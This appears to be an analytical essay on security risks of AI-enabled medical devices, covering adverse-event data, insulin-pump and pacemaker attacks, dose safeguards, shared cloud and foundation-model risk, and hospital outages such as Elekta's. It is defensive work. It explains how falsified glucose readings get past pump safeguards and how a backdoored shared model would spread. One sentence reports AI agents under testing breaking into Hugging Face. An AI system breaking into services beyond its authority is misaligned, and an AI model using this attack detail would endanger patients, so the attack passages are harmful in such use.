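Most of these experiments provide little evidence about missed findings, although those may be the more dangerous error. Many of Kim's readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested something close to a missing flag. Clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, and wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy. Withholding those predictions reduced the drop overall, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. This happened only among clinicians new to AI, some of whom may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was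 wrong.

### Silent and visible failures

Between January 2015 and October 2021, the FDA's public database received 266 reports of safety problems with 25 devices that used machine learning. Patients came to harm in 43 of these events, or 16%. Most of the others involved a hazard that could have caused harm in different circumstances.

Problems in collecting data accounted for 218 events, or 82% of the total. In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical fault, and one model of mammography machine accounted for most of them. Only 15 events involved faulty data that the device went on to process, so the 82% figure is weak evidence for the concern Mitra and colleagues use it to support, that attackers could feed false data to a model. Errors in the algorithm caused another 25 events. Mistakes in using a device caused just 18, but ten of those harmed someone,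 which made them about four times as likely to do harm as faults in the device.

Ordinary devices typically fail the way the mammography machine does. It stops in the middle of a scan, and the operator knows at once. Staff repeat the scan or move the patient to another machine, and call an engineer. Such failures can still harm patients. More than half of the 43 harmful events consisted of extra X-ray exposure, often because staff had to repeat a scan. But the harm is mostly limited to the patients present when the machine failed.

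A silent failure continues until somebody notices a pattern. Suppose a hospital sees 30 brain bleeds a month and its CT service normally flags 97% of them, missing about one. If an attacker lowers the rate to 90%, the service misses about three. The untampered service would also miss three or more in roughly 6% of months, so even a hospital that compared every flag with the final report might attribute one bad month to chance. If the attacker lowered the rate to 50%, the service would miss about 15, and staff would almost certainly investigate. The need to stay hidden therefore limits how much harm an attacker can do to patients in general, but it doesn't protect one chosen patient, because a single miss forms no pattern.

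Safety reports may not reveal tampering, because people report a machine that stops, but a cancer that a tampered model missed would probably look like any other missed cancer. Later analyses have not solved this problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death). *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and classified 108 as possibly related to AI and another 148 as having too little information to tell.

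Manufacturers and users find some wrong outputs. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 AI-enabled devices, 60 of which manufacturers had recalled, in a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, ahead of delays and loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

### Symptoms, repeat tests and other evidence

Doctors seldom act on one output alone. They talk to the patient, order blood tests and compare new scans with old ones, and any of these can expose a wrong result. In 11 of the 266 events in the FDA's reports, users recognised a problem in time to prevent harm, and some of them stopped an overdose of insulin or radiation. In another event, a device wrongly indicated good blood flow in the arteries of a patient who had just had a heart attack. A second analysis gave a much worse result, and after further tests the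 patient had an emergency procedure.

Five other reports show that people sometimes act on their symptoms despite a reassuring device reading. Each person had used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and received a "normal" rhythm reading. The monitor was not designed to detect heart attacks, so the reading may have been accurate about rhythm. Two people sought help without delay, one waited because of the reading, and the reports on the other two are unclear.

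Other evidence protects the patient if it comes from outside the compromised system, it arrives before the harm, and someone has a reason to look for it. All three conditions are usually met when the system reports a tumour that isn't there. The doctor orders a biopsy or another scan, which will probably find nothing, though the patient has had a frightening few weeks and perhaps an unnecessary procedure. Two of Kim's readers said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a false finding tends to lead to the tests that correct it.

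When a finding is missed, clinicians often stop testing because the result is negative, though symptoms may prompt them to resume. A patient with a brain bleed usually has a severe headache or weakness, and an emergency doctor who expects a bleed will look again at a scan that shows none. In screening, most patients feel well, so they have no symptoms that contradict the result.

A repeat test is also less useful if the new scan passes through the same scanner, archive or model. Mirsky and colleagues found that their software could make a false tumour appear to grow from one scan to the next, which doctors take as strong evidence of cancer. If an attacker removed a real tumour from a scan and then left the network, a later scan would probably reveal it, but with yearly screening the tumour would have had another year to grow.

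## When the device acts on the patient without a human decision

An automated insulin pump delivers insulin day and night without anyone's approval. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues point out in *GlucOS* (2024) that too much insulin can kill within hours. When a device misreads a scan, by comparison, doctors may have weeks or months to find the mistake. Injected insulin cannot be removed, so a wearer who notices an overdose has to eat sugar until the insulin wears off.

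### How the pump chooses a dose

Doctors in the United States measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make insulin, try to stay between 70 and 180. Levels below 70 are the more urgent danger, while long periods above 180 damage the blood vessels. A typical pump system repeats the same cycle about every five minutes:

1. The sensor sends the latest glucose reading.
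2. Software predicts the glucose level 30 to 60 minutes ahead. It uses recent readings and the insulin that is still active, since a dose can take up to six hours to act fully.
3. The software compares the prediction with a target and calculates a dose.
4. It checks the dose against limits, such as a maximum amount per hour, and stops delivery if it predicts a low.
5. The pump delivers the insulin. An alarm sounds if the readings go too low or too high.

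The basic calculation for a correction dose is

dose = (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin still active,

where the correction factor is the drop in glucose that one unit of insulin causes.

Wearers should still tell the system about meals before eating, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Adolfsson, Hanas and colleagues, 2024), but the software makes most of the decisions. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) followed about 9,000 users of one system for a year. The typical user had the system in automatic mode 94% of the time, and the share of time users spent in the healthy glucose range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%. A security measure that led people to switch off the automation would therefore cause harm too.

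### A false reading of 190

Suppose a patient has a target of 110 mg/dL, a correction factor of 40 and no active insulin. The true glucose level is 120, which calls for (120 − 110) / 40 = 0.25 units. Someone falsifies the sensor reading so that the pump receives 190 instead. The formula now gives

(190 − 110) / 40 = 2 units.

Two units lower glucose by 80, which would take the patient from 120 to about 40, a dangerous level.

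Commercial insulin pumps have limits that would change this dose. The table shows the effect of some of them for a patient who uses 45 units a day, including 0.9 units an hour of background insulin, if the software predicts a steady glucose level of 190. It leaves out food and other adjustments.

| Rule | Extra insulin | Resulting glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 2 units | 40 |
| Control-IQ: give 60% of the correction, at most once an hour | 1.2 units | 72 |
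| MiniMed 780G: correct only to 120, and give at most 8% of daily insulin in 45 minutes | 1.75 units | 50 |
| Omnipod 5: give at most four times the background rate | 2 units over at least 44 minutes | 40 if the false readings continue |

The 60% rule prevents most of the harm from a single false reading. The Omnipod limit also helps if the error is brief, because true readings arrive before the pump has delivered much. The 8% cap makes no difference here, since it allows this patient 3.6 units.

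If the false reading of 190 continues, the 60% rule may not prevent an overdose. If a quarter of the first dose has acted after an hour, 0.9 units are still active. The formula then gives another 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 units, and the pump delivers 60% of that, or 0.66. The total is 1.86 units, enough to bring the patient down to about 46. Subtracting active insulin slows the overdose but doesn't stop it. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* lists active insulin among Control-IQ's inputs, and *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* describes its use in Omnipod 5.

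Several other safeguards fail because they rely on the same false reading. The MiniMed checks whether a correction would push glucose below 79 within two hours, but from a false reading of 190 it would predict a safe 120. Control-IQ stops background insulin when it predicts a level below 70, but if an attacker added 70 to every reading, it would not do so until the patient's true glucose had reached zero. The low-glucose alarm would fail to sound for the same reason. A finger-prick test would show the true level of 120, but the wearer would need a reason to do one.

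A missing reading is less dangerous than a false one, because Control-IQ returns to the wearer's preset insulin rates after 20 minutes without a sensor connection.

### Attacks on learned glucose models

Mitra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated insulin systems on the market did not use machine learning. Venugopalan's team explains that manufacturers avoid neural networks in particular because one bad prediction from an opaque model could be fatal.

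In *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026) expect AI to manage many of these systems soon. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a research controller that already combines a neural forecast with a program that learns its dosing from the results of earlier doses. Some existing products also use AI to recommend insulin doses, and Bemporad, De Domenico and Pozzilli (2026), in *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*, describe decision-support tools whose advice clinicians can override.

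In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues attacked a neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. They chose a published model because the model in the commercial app they wanted to study is secret. Their data came from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. They assumed an attacker who could change the sensor readings on their way to the app and see the patient's other data, but could not see inside the model.

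The aim was to make the model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low, so that the app would recommend insulin. For normal readings, this worked 67.4% to 100% of the time during fasting, depending on the patient, and 44.2% to 97.9% of the time after meals. For dangerously low readings after meals, it worked 28% to 100% of the time.

These figures are only limited evidence of a flaw in the neural network. Each false reading had to be above 125 for a fasting patient or above 180 after a meal, the study's thresholds for high glucose. A model given high readings should predict high glucose, and the formula in the worked example would fail in the same way. The researchers also altered stored data rather than a live radio signal, and tested only the prediction, without simulating a dose. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) studies a similar attack on a system with an anomaly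 detector. That system is not fully closed-loop, because the patient must approve each dose.

An attack on a learned dosing controller comes closer to a weakness of the model itself. Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, took a small neural network that reads 37 pairs of recent glucose and insulin values, 74 numbers in all, and chooses the next dose. Two other networks estimate the lowest and highest safe doses and raise an alarm if the chosen dose falls outside that range. The attacker knows the weights and looks for a list of small changes, *d*, to the input *x*:

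maximise dose(*x* + *d*), while keeping dose(*x* + *d*) below the alarm limit.

This kind of network is made of straight-line pieces, so standard optimisation software can search it exactly instead of following a gradient.

In one test, the correct dose was 204 on the paper's scale. Changing one input never raised it to 210 or more. Changing two inputs raised it to between 210 and 215 for 13 of the 2,701 possible pairs, and no pair raised it higher. In a broader test on 201 sets of inputs, small changes to two inputs raised the dose by at least 10 in 0.4% of attempts. Small changes to all 74 inputs always raised it by at least 20. The paper gives these doses in mg/dL, a unit for glucose, so only the proportions mean much.

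An attacker needs only one working pair, and the software could try all 2,701 in under 17 seconds, well before the next reading. But the overdose in that first test was only about 3–5%. Kashyap and colleagues argue that many small overdoses could add up to a lethal one, but they did not simulate a patient. As glucose fell, true readings would normally make the controller give less insulin, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying the data for hours.

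Mitra and colleagues looked for possible attacks across the whole system, using a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst diagrams every part that measures, decides or acts, asks which action would be unsafe, and works backwards to the false information that could cause it. For an insulin system, the unsafe action is giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already low. The researchers built software to search public databases for known flaws in each part, then used a language model to describe how an attacker might exploit them.

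One part of this software looks for published attacks on the type of model in a device, and it found relevant ones for four of the five devices tested. For a product that predicts insulin doses, the language model produced a nine-step scenario that started with a flaw in the patient's home router and ended with an overdose, though nobody carried it out. The program writes such scenarios whether or not the device already has a safeguard against them, so analysts have to discard those that would fail. The method is good at finding routes that a check of the pump alone would miss, but it doesn't show how many would work. *SAMD* (2026) presents another tool for finding false-data attacks of this kind.

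### Limiting the dose whatever the model recommends

A manufacturer could limit what the model can do to the patient in case someone compromises the model. Venugopalan and colleagues built an insulin system on this principle. A neural network proposes doses in advance, for example before a meal raises glucose. A much simpler program calculates a dose from the current reading and the insulin still active. The system lets the network's total over the past three hours exceed the simpler program's total by no more than three hours' worth of background insulin.

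This limit works because the body constantly releases glucose, so insulin given too early can replace some of what the patient would have needed later. The patient in the worked example would be allowed 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 units. That is still enough to cause low blood glucose if the network is wrong, as the researchers acknowledge, but the limit prevents an unlimited overdose.

The researchers tested the limit on 21 virtual patients in an FDA-approved simulator, using a malicious model that gave ten times the proper insulin dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL the whole time, which would probably have killed real people. With it, they spent 78.2% of their time in the healthy range, compared with 88.4% under a non-malicious model. The average doesn't show how low their glucose went during the rest of the time, and the researchers did not test subtler attacks. With a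 non-malicious model, the limit slightly reduced time in range, from 93.5% to 92.9% for adults and from 85.2% to 82.4% for adolescents.

As a last defence, the design also warns the wearer of approaching low glucose. It predicts the low by fitting a straight line to the past 20 minutes of readings and extending it by 15 minutes. Six students used these alerts for two months and spent less time with low glucose, though none of them was under attack. One student lost the alerts on a canoeing trip because they depended on the internet, so the team moved them into the main app on the phone.

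However, the researchers assumed that the sensor could be trusted. The simple program uses the same readings as the neural network, so a false reading of 190 would cause errors in both.

*Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, published in September 2026, tries to protect both the incoming signal and the outgoing command. It simulates a pacemaker. In the simulation, the attacker has stolen valid login details, so the device accepts a malicious command as genuine.

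The first part repairs the heart signal with an autoencoder, a network that learns to restore damaged recordings. The researchers added noise, a gap of a third of a second or electrical interference to recordings from four people. This reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to between 32% and 52%, and the repair brought it back above 91%. But these disturbances imitate hardware problems and weren't designed to fool the network, so the result doesn't show that the repair would remove an adversarial input.

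The second part is a mathematical limit called a control barrier function. Let *x* be the heart rate, *u* the pacing command and 140 beats a minute the highest safe rate. The closer *x* gets to 140, the more slowly the filter lets it rise. The filter chooses the *u* closest to the requested command that satisfies

0.8(*u* − 75) ≤ 0.8(*x* − 75) + 0.8(140 − *x*),

where 75 is the resting heart rate. When the attacker requested 300 beats a minute, the filter cut the command to 140. Repairing the signal alone would have let the command through, because nothing was wrong with the signal.

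With these numbers, *x* cancels out and the condition becomes *u* ≤ 140, so the experiment in effect tested a fixed cap. A false heart-rate reading cannot loosen such a cap, but the more complicated method remains largely untested. The filter also has no lower limit, so it would not stop an attacker from pacing the heart too slowly. The guarantee holds only for the paper's simple model of the heart, and the researchers did not test the filter on a physical pacemaker.

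They suggest using the same approach for insulin. This would be harder, because insulin acts over hours and the right dose changes with every meal. A fixed cap low enough to be safe overnight could leave a patient short of insulin after dinner, while a flexible cap would depend on a glucose reading that an attacker might have changed. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) proposes a provably safe method for insulin that allows for uncertainty about how the patient's body responds, which is a different problem from a false reading.

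### Pumps and implants that use no AI

Attackers can cause this kind of harm without a learned model. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall of remote controllers for insulin pumps over a possible security flaw. The recall was in the FDA's most serious class and affected more than 90,000 users. Another recall covered over 64,000 pumps because an unauthorized person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly, change the settings and control insulin delivery.

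Heart implants have had similar problems. Kashyap and colleagues cite earlier research that demonstrated radio attacks on pacemakers, and Elnawawy and colleagues cite a report that fears of hacking led to a recall of 500,000 pacemakers. In 2013 former US vice president Dick Cheney revealed that the wireless function of his heart implant had been switched off for fear that someone could use it to stop his heart.

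The underlying flaws were mostly familiar. Mitra and colleagues reviewed 140 public records of security weaknesses in medical devices from 1999 to 2018 and found that poor password handling and weak access control were among the most common. Attack code was publicly available for 18 of the weaknesses. An intruder who can send commands directly to a pump has no reason to fool its glucose model, so the ordinary-security view seems right for the pumps people wear today.

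### What a learned controller adds

A learned controller is harder to predict, because no engineer can check every combination of 74 inputs to a neural network. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) tested glucose forecasts around exercise, high-fat meals and alcohol. The neural network made smaller errors than a widely used mathematical model, but its uncertainty was high in safety-critical situations. The large differences between patients in Elnawawy's experiment suggest a similar problem, since a manufacturer that tested an attack on one patient's model could badly misjudge the danger to another patient.

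It also tends to use more data, which gives an attacker more to falsify. The records in that experiment included heart rate, sleep and movement as well as glucose, insulin and meals. Even a flaw that only lets an attacker read data can help them, because knowing when the patient ate makes it easier to invent believable glucose readings. Ordinary bugs can corrupt this data too. Mitra and colleagues list a recall of 126,271 units of a diabetes product because its app might record the same glucose reading twice.

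A slow bias is especially hard to notice because no single reading or dose looks wrong. A controller tries to bring the reported glucose to the target, so if every reading is too high by the same amount,

true glucose ≈ target − bias.

Suppose an attacker makes a glucose sensor read too high, and increases the error by 2 mg/dL an hour. After 20 hours the error is 40 mg/dL, and the screen shows a healthy 110 when the patient's glucose is 70. This would mislead a fixed dosing formula as well as a learned model. But a learned model could also be made to give insulin doses near the top of the normal range, if someone poisoned its training data or altered its weights. Accurate sensor readings would limit the harm in that case, because the automatic stop and the low-glucose alarm would still work.

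A device that learns from the patient's own history could make a slow attack worse. Some conventional pumps already base their settings on how much insulin they have recently delivered. If false readings raised a patient's daily insulin from 45 to 54 units, a cap set at 8% of the daily total would rise from 3.6 to 4.3 units. A model that retrained on those days might similarly treat the overdoses as normal.

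### Machines in the operating room

Surgical robots can also injure someone immediately, but with the ones Mitra and colleagues discuss, a surgeon directs every movement from a console. In earlier work, some of the same researchers analysed over 10,000 reports of safety problems with these robots from a 14-year period. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on them. An intruder could change the surgeon's commands before they reach the instruments, even if the robot doesn't use a learned model.

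Having a person in charge may not help if there is no time to check the device's output. Elnawawy and colleagues examined an AI-enabled monitor that surgeons use to track the condition of a patient's nerves during spinal operations. The surgeon makes every decision, but the researchers still rated a wrong output as potentially fatal because the surgeon might have to act before anyone could check it.

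## How one compromised model or service reaches many devices

An attacker with access to the system that sends out an insulin pump's updates could reach everyone who wears that model, whereas falsifying individual wearers' glucose readings harms one person at a time. Manufacturers also share cloud services, foundation models and software libraries, so a single fault can appear in products that look unrelated.

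### Five ways for a fault to spread

In the imaginary CT service that checks scans for 100 hospitals, an intruder who alters the model in the cloud changes the next answer each hospital receives, without any hospital installing anything. A break-in to the manufacturer's own software affects that manufacturer's customers, but a break-in to the part that the cloud provider runs could affect several manufacturers at once. Chase and colleagues explain that some manufacturers rent only computing power and maintain the operating system and applications themselves, while others rent a ready-made platform or a finished application.

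Cloud systems usually have spare servers that take over when one breaks down. They protect well against broken hardware but not against an altered model, because every spare runs a copy of the same model.

A model update typically spreads more slowly because hospitals or wearers have to install it, and those who delay are safe for a while. But it can reach devices that work without a network, such as the pump. Manufacturers that build for the cloud tend to release software through an automated pipeline that assembles, tests and distributes each version. An attacker inside the pipeline can alter the product before release, and customers then install it as a genuine update. Chase and colleagues add that an attack could shut the pipeline down and delay new products. It would presumably delay security fixes too.

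A fault in a foundation model can reach products from competing companies. Suppose a hospital buys a report-writing tool, a triage product and a patient advice app from three manufacturers, and all three products call the same model. If an attacker plants a backdoor in that model, all three products have it from the day the model's owner releases the compromised version. The effects would differ, because each manufacturer instructs the model and filters its answers differently. For now, this matters more for hospital software that isn't regulated as a medical device, because generative AI has not yet appeared on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

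MONAI is a free software library for medical imaging AI, a collection of ready-made code that developers build into their own programs. To save time and money, its users often download a model that someone else has trained and build on it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, versions of MONAI up to 1.5.0 loaded model files safely in one part of the code but unsafely in others. A malicious model file could therefore run commands on a developer's computer, and an intruder with that access might alter the next product before release. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-58757* page also lists a flaw of the same type from September 2026, in a different part of MONAI, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Neither record describes an attack on a manufacturer.

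The libraries people download models from are also targets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public library that had hosted the altered model PoisonGPT, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR.

Finally, an adversarial input that fools one copy of a locked model will fool the others. This is probably the weakest of the five channels, because the attacker still has to get an altered scan into each hospital. But once an attacker has computed a patch like those Finlayson and colleagues tested, they can easily reuse it across hospitals.

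### The arithmetic of 100 hospitals

The earlier comparison of 100 separate servers with one shared service gave the same average for both, but left out how rarely separate servers fail together. If each server has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance that exactly *k* hospitals suffer one is

P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals out of 100. The table compares this with a shared service that has the same 1% risk, and with one that is five times safer.

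| Hospitals affected in a year | 100 separate servers | Shared service, 1% risk | Shared service, 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 61.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 9 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or more | about 1 in 13 million | 1% (all 100) | 0.2% (all 100) |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The safer provider reduces the average loss from one hospital a year to one every five years, and in 998 years out of 1,000 there is no loss at all. However, when a loss does occur, it still affects 100 hospitals. A loss of ten or more hospitals is also about 26,000 times as likely as with separate servers. To make such a loss as rare as it is with separate servers, the provider would have to be about 130,000 times safer than a hospital, which is not realistic.

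Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals affected. If losing 100 hospitals at once is exactly 100 times as bad as losing one, only the average number lost matters, and the safer shared service is clearly better. But a hospital that fails alone can send its patients to its neighbours, which doesn't work when 100 hospitals in the same region fail together. As an illustration, if harm grows with the square of the number affected, losing ten hospitals is 100 times as bad as losing one. Counting the loss of one hospital as 1 unit of harm, the yearly average is then about 2 units for the separate servers, 100 for the shared service with a 1% risk and 20 for the safer one. On this assumption, the provider would have to be about 50 times safer than a hospital for the shared service to cause no more harm on average than separate servers.

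The calculation understates the chance of losing many separate servers at once because it treats them as independent, although hospitals often run the same operating system, security software and imaging product. Suppose that a tenth of each hospital's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all 100 share. The chance of losing all of them in the same year is then 0.1% instead of practically zero, which is half the risk of a total loss with the safer shared service. Moving a model from the cloud to a hospital's own computer therefore removes much less of the shared risk than the table suggests, unless the software on that computer also differs from other hospitals' software.

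### The Elekta attack of 2021

Radiotherapy departments have already lost a shared service. Patients usually come in five days a week and receive a small part of the total dose at each session. A record-and-verify system stores the treatment plan and records the doses already given. The Swedish radiotherapy equipment maker Elekta sells one called MOSAIQ, which some American hospitals used through Elekta's cloud. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at Yale New Haven Health downloaded each patient's plan from the cloud to the linear accelerator, the machine that delivers the radiation.

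Elekta's cloud went down twice in April 2021. The company discovered ransomware early on 6 April, and about 170 US customers lost service. It told Becker's Hospital Review that it had restored everything by 9 April, and that fewer than 50 of the 170 had trouble treating patients. A longer outage began around 20 April. The FDA (2021) recorded it as a device recall covering six versions of MOSAIQ on Elekta's older cloud, with "Malware attack" as the reason. An Elekta spokesman put the number of disrupted sites at about 42, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Cyber attack disrupts cancer care* (2021). Chase and colleagues' figure of more than 170 facilities with affected cancer treatment seems too high, because it matches the number of customers who lost service rather than the number who could not treat patients.

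Siochi and colleagues report that the intruder used compromised login details. Elekta then cut off access to the cloud to stop the malware from spreading to its customers. Hospitals could not safely continue treatment without the plans and dose records, even though nothing was wrong with their own networks, planning software or treatment machines.

*Are you ready for a cyberattack?* (Pinkham, Sala and colleagues, 2021) describes how treatment stopped at six Yale sites, which together treated about 260 patients a day on 12 machines. After two days, the department began moving patients from its three Elekta machines to a nearby independent hospital that had a machine with a matching beam. The other nine machines, made by Varian, could read a treatment plan from a local file, so staff loaded the plans by hand, repeated all the safety checks, and kept a checklist and a paper chart for every patient.

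Elekta had promised to restore the service on the fifth day, but that day it told the department to expect at least another week. The staff decided to build their own MOSAIQ server from scratch. The Elekta machines were ready to use it 13 days after the attack, and the Varian machines by day 20. Some patients continued on the manual system until day 57 because entering all their records into the new server was more work than the exhausted staff could manage.

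The department also had to work out how much radiation each patient had already received. If a plan calls for 30 sessions and the patient has had 17, a mistake of one in the count means a wrong total dose. The staff pieced the numbers together from three sources:

- doctors' weekly notes, which the hospital had copied into its main patient records
- notes on paper and on computers that doctors and therapists had kept for themselves
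- a spreadsheet that the treatment planners used to organise their work

Elekta later recovered a list of prescribed and delivered doses from the old cloud, last updated within three minutes of the attack. The department was partly lucky to have the three local sources, since none had been set up as a backup for the cloud.

Another hospital, which QuadShot News' *Into the breach* identifies as Thomas Jefferson, had a better starting point. Its main record system regularly received data from MOSAIQ, so staff could look up who was in treatment and what dose each patient had received. *How to Respond to a Ransomware Attack?* (Harrison, Sullivan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the department treated nobody in the first 24 hours, half its patients within 48 hours and 95% within a week.

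At Yale, most patients missed at least two days of treatment and some waited more than two weeks. Hospital officials described the disruption more simply at the time, as a six-day pause affecting about 200 patients, according to Yale Daily News' *YNHHS pauses radiotherapy treatment for six days after software breach*. It is uncertain how much the delays harmed patients. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* explains that tumours can grow faster when a patient misses sessions, but one cancer specialist said missing one or two may not matter much, depending on the length of the treatment. Pinkham and colleagues count the delays but do not report whether any cancers came back.

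### Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike

Two larger failures followed in 2024. Change Healthcare, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims, approvals and prescriptions between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records in the United States. On 21 February a ransomware group encrypted much of its system. American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) gives the results of a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in early March:

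| Effect | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Financial effect | 94% |
| Direct effect on patient care | 74% |
| Patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' approvals | nearly 40% |
| Switching to another company was difficult or very difficult | 67% |

The association represents hospitals and was asking the government for support, and hospitals with serious problems may have been more likely to answer. "Direct effect on patient care" could also mean anything from a late approval to a cancelled operation. The answers about switching are perhaps the most useful here, because most hospitals could not easily move to another company in the middle of a crisis, even though others offered the same service. The association's later review, *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, adds that 60% needed between two weeks and three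 months to return to normal after Change Healthcare restored its service.

*Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) puts the cost of responding to the attack at $2.4 billion and the number of people whose health data the attackers compromised at 100 million. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* gives a later count of close to 195 million people.

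In an accident on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon software to millions of Windows computers, which crashed and restarted. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). The researchers could measure the effect because they were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks.

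The team then tried to identify 1,098 services that had gone down. It classed 239 of them (21.8%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading patients' records. Of the outages with a reported recovery time, about 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The study covered only hospitals that use record software from one company, Epic, and the researchers did not confirm with clinicians that care had suffered. The timing leaves little doubt about the cause, though. One type of connection to hospitals' record systems normally failed about six times a day across the whole group, but it failed 128 times on 19 July.

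In the CrowdStrike outage, a third of the hospitals studied had trouble on the same day, even though each had its own computers and they did not share a cloud service for patient care. Many of their computers ran the same security program. A common flaw like this makes the figure of one in 13 million unrealistic.

### From outages to wrong answers

The Elekta, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike incidents show that hospitals depend on outside companies whose failure stops their work within hours, and that many hospitals have no quick replacement. A shared AI service would have the same connections to its customers, and an altered model would reach them through those connections just as an outage does. All three incidents were losses of availability and none was an integrity attack on an AI model, so they cannot show how many patients such an attack would harm.

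The Elekta case also suggests that an intruder who can stop a service may be able to alter it. Ransomware overwrites the files it encrypts, and someone who can overwrite a dose record could in principle write a different dose, though making the false record believable would take more knowledge and patience. A patient's lawsuit, *Harrington v. Elekta Inc*, alleges that the attackers had access from about 2 to 20 April 2021. If that is right, they still had access when Elekta announced that everything was working again. The allegation concerns stolen data, and these accounts contain no report of a falsified dose.

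The two kinds of harm overlap, because losing records can itself lead to wrong treatment. After malware hit the University of Vermont's hospital network in 2020, three radiotherapy patients there received one session too many or too few. Staff discovered the errors only after restoring the old system. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, mention a worse case, the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves London hospitals. Reports linked that attack to 170 incidents of harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and to one confirmed death.

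An integrity attack could last much longer than an outage because nobody would notice it immediately. A shared service offers a better chance of detecting the attack, however, because it handles more cases. If the share of brain bleeds flagged fell from 97% to 90%, a hospital with 30 bleeds a month could mistake the change for chance. Across 100 such hospitals, which together have about 700 bleeds a week, the number missed each week would rise from about 21, give or take four or five, to about 70.

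Anyone with all the results in one place would see the change within a week. To make that possible, the hospitals have to send the radiologists' final reports back to the manufacturer, and somebody has to compare them with the flags.

### Losing the second opinion

A patient who doubts a result can go to another hospital. This works because a second doctor, with other equipment, will usually make different mistakes. Suppose two hospitals use unrelated models, each of which misses 3% of brain bleeds. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bleed in

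0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009

of cases, or nine in 10,000. If the two hospitals use the same locked model on the same scan, both miss it in 300 of 10,000, and the second reading by the model has added nothing.

An attack makes the difference larger. If someone alters the first model so that it misses half of all bleeds, and the second hospital uses an unrelated, unaltered model that misses 3%, the share missed by both is 0.5 × 0.03, or 1.5%. If the second hospital relies on the same altered service, that share is 50%. The radiologist there may still see the bleed, but knows that the software at two hospitals found nothing and could easily mistake this for two independent pieces of evidence.

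The benefit of using unrelated models is smaller in practice than in this calculation, because models tend to make errors on some of the same cases. Buying from different manufacturers also doesn't guarantee unrelated errors if their models are built on the same foundation model.

Patients benefited from differences between hospitals during the Elekta attack. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta was able to move patients from Emory St. Joseph's to its other hospitals because only St. Joseph's used Elekta. Yale's patients went to a hospital outside its system. If all the nearby hospitals had kept their treatment plans in the same cloud, these patients would have had nowhere nearby to go.

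Yet hospitals also have a good reason to buy the same equipment. Yale could transfer patients quickly because the other hospital had a machine with a matching beam, and Siochi and colleagues advise health systems to standardise their devices and software so that patients can move between sites. Standardising helps when one site fails, but makes things worse when the fault is in a product that all the sites have bought. The best arrangement for radiotherapy is probably matching machines with separate record systems. The equivalent for AI would be for hospitals to exchange scans freely without all relying on the same model to read them.

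### How concentrated the suppliers are

Radiotherapy is a concentrated market. Elekta's *Annual Report 2020/21* (2021) put the company's worldwide share at 42% and identified two leading makers of linear accelerators, Elekta and Siemens Healthineers, which owns Varian. Market share is only a rough guide to shared risk, because the outage affected customers on Elekta's older cloud, while a hospital that ran the same MOSAIQ software on its own server could keep working.

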